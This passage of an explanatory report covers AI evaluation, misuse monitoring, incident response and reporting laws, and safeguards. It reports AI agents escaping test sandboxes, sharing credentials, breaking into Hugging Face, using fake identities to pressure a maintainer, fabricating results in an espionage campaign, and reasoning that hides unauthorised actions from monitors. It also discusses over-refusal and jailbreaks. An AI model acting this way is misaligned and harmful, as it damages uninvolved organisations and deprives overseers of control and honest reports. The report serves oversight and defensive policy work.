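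Refusal rates can also mislead because they don't show whether a refusal was necessary. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing to help people who needed support. One that refused every question about biology or cybersecurity would be useless to researchers and defenders. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together.

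Someone still has to decide what a good response is. The paper on safeguarding discusses a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because they weighted safety, engagement and cultural context differently. Many developers use AI graders to save time, but Anthropic warns that these may favour long answers or models from the same company. A grader may also rate a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even when it also contains harmful instructions. Checking graders against human experts helps if the experts agree with each other.

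### Checks that help

Transcripts show why a model got its score. A refusal, a broken tool, an exhausted budget and a lack of ability can all result in a score of zero, and a copied answer can look like a success. CAISI, as the US government's testing centre was then called, built a tool to search its old transcripts and found that models had looked up solutions to cyber challenges online. AISI combines automated monitoring with human review. Reviewers have to examine the model's actions as well as its stated reasons, because it may not have stated any.

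Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. Testers learn more from them if they also vary the prompt's wording and the budget, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a score. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, which saves money that testers can spend on these variations.

Hidden test sets protect against contamination for a while, but when testers send the questions to a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to see them. Testers therefore need an agreement about what the developer can keep, and a supply of new questions.

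A second evaluator can catch errors that the first would repeat, especially if it uses its own tasks and tools. In their study of computing budgets, AISI and Irregular used different private tasks and different limits. Both found that recent models benefited from larger budgets, which makes it much less likely that the effect came from a quirk in one test. AISI and its US counterpart have also jointly tested the cyber abilities of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

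The second evaluator also has to be free to publish an unwelcome result. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

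## Monitoring how released models are used

After releasing a model, a developer can observe some of the ways people use it, including ones nobody tested. But nearly all users are doing nothing wrong, which makes the few exceptions hard to find.

### One conversation, from flag to ban

Suppose someone asks Heron, the invented model, for a program that collects passwords from other people's browsers. A classifier scores how likely the conversation is to be harmful. It runs on every conversation, so it has to be fast and use little compute, and it makes many mistakes. If the score is above a set level, a slower and more capable model reads the whole exchange and checks for innocent explanations, such as a security course.

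If the second model also rates the conversation as harmful, software searches the rest of the account for other flagged conversations, and for payment details or network addresses shared with accounts the developer has already closed. An investigator then reads the material and tries to work out what the user is doing. The developer may take no action, warn the user, restrict the account, or close it.

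Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes similar stages. The company's investigators also try to identify who is behind an account, where the evidence allows, and they use tips from partners and public sources, so a case doesn't have to start with a classifier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Reviewers noticed that the work would take place at a military institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. They investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic informed governments and other laboratories,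 banned the accounts, and worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, but the operator regained access within days.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The second check, which is independent of the classifier, confirms 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for ten million conversations.

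| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After the second check | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each check multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by the rate at which it flags harmful conversations, divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones:

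(1/99,999) × (0.99/0.001) × (0.95/0.01) ≈ 0.94

Odds of 0.94 to 1 are a probability of about 48%. Catching every harmful conversation would hardly change this probability. Lowering the classifier's false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about 9% of its flags would then be correct before any second check.

The second check largely determines how many staff the developer needs. If ten million conversations take place each day and a person needs ten minutes to review one, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. After the second check, four people would be enough. The second model reads only about one conversation in a thousand, so it could cost a thousand times as much per conversation as the classifier and only double the total cost.

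If the developer closed accounts at the first flag, it would punish about 100 innocent users for every guilty one. Even after the second check, slightly more than half of the remaining users are innocent, so a person should review each case before the developer takes severe action. Some users are also wrongly flagged more often than others. If a virologist has 200 conversations a year about her work and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, she will get ten flags. Combining signals across her account could then make her look like a persistent offender.

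The calculation depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If both mistake the same technical vocabulary for a sign of harm, the second might wrongly confirm 20% of the flags on harmless conversations instead of 1%. Only about 4.5% of the remaining flags would then be correct.

A developer also can't easily confirm that its classifier catches 99% of misuse. Even if the classifier missed half of the harmful conversations, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one that it missed. The developer therefore has to estimate the catch rate from test conversations, which may not resemble what real offenders write.

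### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Russia who asked Claude for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents. Each request was ordinary, but together they amounted to a plan to get around European export controls.

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns like this without having staff read people's conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and uses the lists to group the summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

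Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model leaves private details out of both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the final groups. Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

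Anthropic used Clio to discover and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. It also found topics on which its classifiers flagged too many or too few conversations. But the minimum group size that Clio uses to protect privacy also hides rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of a million will contain about ten. With a minimum of 50, Clio would discard those ten or absorb them into a larger, more harmless group. Clio is therefore much better at detecting large campaigns than at detecting one person planning an attack.

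The privacy protections are also rules of thumb, with no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that an attacker could extract information about another user's conversation despite them. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system that offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy. For any possible set of outputs, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of getting an output in that set by at most a factor of e^ε:

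P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

With an ε of 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so the output reveals little about any one conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's guarantee covers conversations and not people, so the more conversations someone has, the less it protects them. With 20 conversations, the exponent can grow to 10 and the factor to about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

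### Monitoring from outside a company

Each developer sees only its own customers, but *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied agents across many developers using public data. Stein, a researcher at AISI, examined 177,436 tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Human experts agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

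Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI has worked with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring, since many agents moving money at once could destabilise the financial system. Public tools can also give early warning of features that AI developers may add. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

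Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool. The data also doesn't include private tools. General-purpose tools are a growing problem for the method because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a train or empty a bank account. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start to build their own tools as they need them. A regulator can use the method to decide which developments to investigate, but not to identify anyone who is misusing an agent.

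### What the developers have found

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group automated much of its work with AI and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A single consultant to Malian security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio claimed that its service was fully human.

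OpenAI's recent reports are mainly about influence operations. In October 2026 the company banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre that targeted Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. Those reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, but the operators had reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

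Outsiders can sometimes check these accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) accused a supposed Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, of misattributing academic work. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, and she hadn't known it was using her name. Other experts on the site had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank.

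The reports don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and a count of banned accounts can't show how common misuse is without the number of offenders who went undetected. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, the September report contains no cases of misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Safeguards may have prevented such misuse. In one case, classifiers limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. But fewer people could also have had access to some of the strongest models, or misuse of them could have been better hidden and gone undetected.

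### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

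The operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing, and each task looked acceptable on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the campaign was already under way when it was found. In such cases, combining signals across conversations matters more than scoring single conversations.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

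Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human operator could have done by hand. People still selected the targets and approved both the move from exploring a network to attacking it and the final choice of what to steal. Claude also sometimes made up results, claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its work.

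According to AI CERTs, a training company, some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation of Anthropic's account. Their caution is reasonable, since Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, is more cautious than Anthropic about attribution and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". MITRE's entry otherwise follows Anthropic's account closely, so it adds little independent support.

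The 80–90% figure for autonomy is especially hard to assess, and it is less credible than Anthropic's account of how it responded. The figure comes from Anthropic's own analysis of request volumes and activity patterns, and it may understate the human contribution if the few decisions people made were the most important ones.

Its September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes web domains and malware names for some cases. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian espionage group's methods two months earlier.

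### Watching agents

An agent leaves a longer record than a chatbot because the record includes the commands it ran, the files it changed and the tools it used, as well as its messages. Developers can have another model read this record and alert staff to suspicious actions, whether the agent is working for a customer or inside the company.

Long tasks make false alarms more common. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of harmless tasks that take 500 actions. Monitors therefore need a much lower false alarm rate per action, or they have to judge the task as a whole.

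The share of activity that a developer monitors also matters. If harm were spread evenly, a monitor that covers 90% of activity and detects 94% of the harm within it would detect about 85% of all harm. But harm is probably more common in unmonitored activity, because people with something to hide have reason to prefer it. Coverage is easiest when agents run on the developer's own computers. When they run on a customer's computers, the developer sees what passes through the model but may not see what happens next.

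Monitors often read the agent's written reasoning for signs of its intentions. AISI's cheating tests showed that this reasoning can completely omit an unauthorised action. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, meaning that it is harder to tell from what the model writes and does whether it is misbehaving.

### What developers cannot see

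Offenders already combine monitored models with open-weight ones, whose use the developers cannot see. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation that used ChatGPT alongside locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation's campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the operators later asked it for help with their status reports. OpenAI could see those reports but not what the operators did with the local models.

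Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. These agreements protect trade secrets and patient records, and a classifier can still block a request as it arrives. But investigators can't later review what an account did over several months. The platform in the chikungunya case had such an agreement, and its users could still reach Claude through it after the bans. Clio's published analysis also excluded business customers.

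People can also divide their work between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for its conversations and other companies' models for pictures and for suggesting replies to its human workers, so each provider saw only part of the business. Companies can warn each other, but only after one of them has noticed something.

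### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and politics, often in more detail than they would tell a friend. A developer that can search these conversations for terrorists could also search them for dissidents, either by choice or because a government forces it to. Governments do ask for user data, and Anthropic publishes reports on the requests it receives.

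Monitoring can affect people who may have done no harm, as the biological cases show. Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts and, in the chikungunya case, shared its findings with governments, though it says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

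Developers can reply that their staff read very few users' conversations. In the example with two checks, staff would read 194 of ten million conversations, including only one in every 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic also withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. Tamkin and colleagues discuss how others might misuse a system like Clio, and argue that publishing its design helps other developers and the public.

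These replies are stronger for aggregate analysis than for investigations. Differential privacy can hide one person's conversation in a summary of millions, but an investigator has to read what a particular suspect wrote. Limiting who can read conversations, for what reasons, and how long records are kept would reduce the risk to privacy, but users mostly have to trust the developer to follow its own rules.

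Anthropic argues that the only safe approach to advanced biology is to keep some data and check who its users are. Its classifier let two projects on toxins proceed largely unimpeded, because the same work could lead to medicines or poisons and the text alone didn't show which. This is a good argument for keeping records of the small number of people who use a model for such work, but a much weaker one for keeping everyone else's conversations, since most of those have nothing to do with a catastrophic risk.

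## Containing and reporting incidents

Testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. To find out what a model could do for an attacker, testers switch off its safeguards, give it a difficult goal and sometimes connect it to the internet. The main protection for everyone else is the sandbox that contains the model. Biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses must follow strict containment rules, but Gold (2026) pointed out in *What went wrong* that no such rules existed for AI agents. Gold wrote this in July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company.

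### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents using these models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public data set. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

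The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to cheating that training had reinforced and to very persistent work on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents on separate tasks used the board to share login details and continue one another's work, although OpenAI had not meant them to communicate at all.

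The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the string that counted as the answer, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene, as this timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
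| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | OpenAI did not notice |
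| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test, connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network rather than a practice target. Still, staff could easily treat an alert as normal during a cyber test, which is supposed to produce hacking.

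OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. The company also found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and tool set-up could reduce the models' propensity to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Customers therefore face much less danger from this behaviour than the test alone suggests, but testers who remove those protections need much stronger containment than customers do.

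Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the discovery on 19 July. The incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful models, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators had wondered whether incidents like this were stunts.

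OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused some training. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alarm was false.

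Other developers had similar problems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, roughly half of which involved outside parties.

### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, AISI discovered that its tests had also reached real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

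In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

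By these counts, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These ten runs are much weaker evidence about the two models than ten separate incidents would be, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort.

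Unlike OpenAI's agents, AISI's did not escape from their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the instructions they needed.

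The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

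Before resuming these tests, AISI tightened internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation. It also added real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task, and changed its test design to include extra checks that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

These changes make the tests somewhat less realistic, but probably not by much if AISI allows the sites that agents need for tools and blocks the rest. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, whom Gold interviewed, would go further and have engineers test the riskiest models in person at a data centre, with a manual way to cut the network connection. That would be slow and expensive, but may be worthwhile for the few tests that could do the most damage.

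### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices apply to today's agents. They use the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

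National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

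The word "implicit" would cover AISI's case, because deceiving strangers was clearly outside the agents' task even though AISI had not forbidden it. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the result may be a cybersecurity incident, but it is not a control incident.

The agencies arranged the practices in five stages.

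| Stage | Practices | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents only the access they need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, rehearse the response, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define what each agent may do, watch its actions and reasoning, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve the model and the logs, shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
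| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from clean copies and verify that the new controls work before restarting |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify affected parties, notify the government, and share information with the public where appropriate |

The recovery stage includes a precaution specific to AI. If an incident happens during training, the operator should make sure the repair neither rewards the behaviour nor teaches the model to hide it.

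One suggested check is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls catch it. OpenAI's controls could have passed this check after its fixes of 5 and 6 July, which blocked the route it knew about, yet the agents found another route the day after testing resumed. The advice for the preparation stage, to expect agents to find flaws frequently, addresses this problem better. An operator who assumes that the sandbox will fail has a reason to add a second barrier and a monitor that doesn't depend on the sandbox.

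In a TechRadar opinion piece, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for laboratories, while the organisations attacked by the laboratories' agents were not training or testing agents. He or she wants those organisations to keep their own records of what agents do in their systems. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has an interest in this advice, but it is sound, because investigators can see what an agent tried to do from the operator's logs and what it changed from the victim's.

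NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response to cover AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Three laws with reporting duties

Under the practices, reporting is voluntary unless another law requires it. Three laws written for frontier developers require reporting, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

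| Law | Status in December 2026 | What counts as an incident | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the act. In the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
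| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the developer tells a suitable authority, such as the police |
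| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Much the same as in California, after amendments in 2026 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories, including OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines for reporting an incident start when a developer learns that its model was involved. They apply to an initial report, so the developer doesn't have to finish its investigation first.

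California's definition is much narrower. "Catastrophic risk" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage can qualify only through the deception clause. That clause requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but whether they did so by deception is open to dispute, as is whether a hacking test is designed to elicit an attack on the tester.

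The EU act has a different gap because it generally excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was a research model. California's definition of a frontier model does not depend on release.

All three laws place the reporting duty on developers, so they did not require AISI to report its own incident, which it made public about a week after discovering it. The news site The Vanguard USA reports that a US Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

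### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar puts the delay at 84 days, which dates the access to about 18 June.

None of the three laws was written for an incident in Australia, but their deadlines are useful for comparison. This table shows when a report would have been due if each law had applied and the access had counted as an incident. It uses the earliest and latest dates in August when OpenAI could have learned of the access.

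| Rule | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 6 August | 5 September |
| California (15 days) | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York (72 hours) | 4 August | 3 September |

A report on 10 September would have missed the European and New York deadlines no matter when in August OpenAI learned of the access. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

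But the access might not have counted as a reportable incident. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, California and New York would have required a report only under the deception clause. Europe would have required one if the breach was serious, which would depend on what the agent reached or changed.

Even a report made on time would have gone to authorities in the EU, California or New York, because these laws don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. The US practices include notifying that organisation, as well as third parties that were not the agent's final target, but they are voluntary and were published five weeks after Australia was told. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would not have helped Australia either.

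The delay could also have destroyed evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia had followed that practice, it would have had six days to save its records of the access before they expired.

### Do reporting duties discourage looking?

OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first 44 of the 84 days. The deadlines in these laws would not have shortened that period, because they run from when the developer finds out. Strict reporting duties could lead to fewer discoveries, because a developer that never searches its old test runs has nothing to report, while one that searches carefully risks fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

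The incentive is real because outsiders often fail to notice incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact, two had not detected anything and might never have known without the review. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruders without help, so a developer can't count on an incident staying hidden.

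Lawmakers have tried to make reporting less risky for developers and their staff. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and protects staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The EU act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. The US agencies invite developers to share near-misses voluntarily, and want those reports to explain both what the agent compromised and why it acted as it did. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates formal notification of an authority from the continuous exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments. A developer may be more willing to discuss a near-miss if doing so doesn't start a regulatory case.

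None of this gives complete protection. National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. It notes that the practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for a company, but it could make staff slower to share the timelines and transcripts that victims need.

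Confidentiality makes reporting an incident less damaging for a developer but gives it little reason to search for incidents, so requiring the search is more direct. The EU code asks signatories to have methods for identifying serious incidents, and large developers in California must follow safety frameworks that explain how they identify and respond to critical incidents. A developer that stopped looking could then break its commitments even if it never found an incident. Regulators would need records to prove this, which is one reason to preserve logs. SC Media's commentary proposes that evaluators also record the exact configuration of every test, so that when someone discovers a faulty set-up months later, the evaluator can identify all the runs that used it.

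A developer that reports ten incidents may have weaker containment than one that reports none, or it may have searched more of its logs. If regulators asked for the number of runs searched as well as the number of incidents found, they could begin to distinguish these cases, and developers would have less reason to fear that a thorough search would make them look worse than their rivals.

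## Reducing the risk: safeguards in the model and around it

A developer that finds a harmful capability can try to remove it from the model, train the model not to use it, or stop people from reaching it. Each of these measures makes the model less useful, costs money or causes inconvenience, and most of them work only while the developer controls the weights.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. If the developer first removes documents about a dangerous subject, the model has much less chance to learn it.

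In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched every document for terms linked to hazardous biology and flagged the roughly 8% that contained enough of them to raise concern. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

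The filtered models scored no better than guessing on a test of hazardous biology that hid the answer options. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filter's effect also withstood extensive fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with a model's weights can do on data of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

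But ten times a very small cost can still be small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that it finds through a search or that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger in this case, because anyone who can find a document can read it without a model. This argument is more convincing for a trained biologist than for a novice, who may need the model to explain the document.

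Filters on real training data can also be much less thorough. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. The models kept their useful abilities, but their advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only 33%.

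### Training a model to refuse or forget

After pretraining, developers reward a model for answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse. This is cheaper than filtering the pretraining data because the developer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, and the model can still discuss the same biology with a student. However, the model sometimes refuses legitimate users too.

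Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a user can still bring it out with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a subject.

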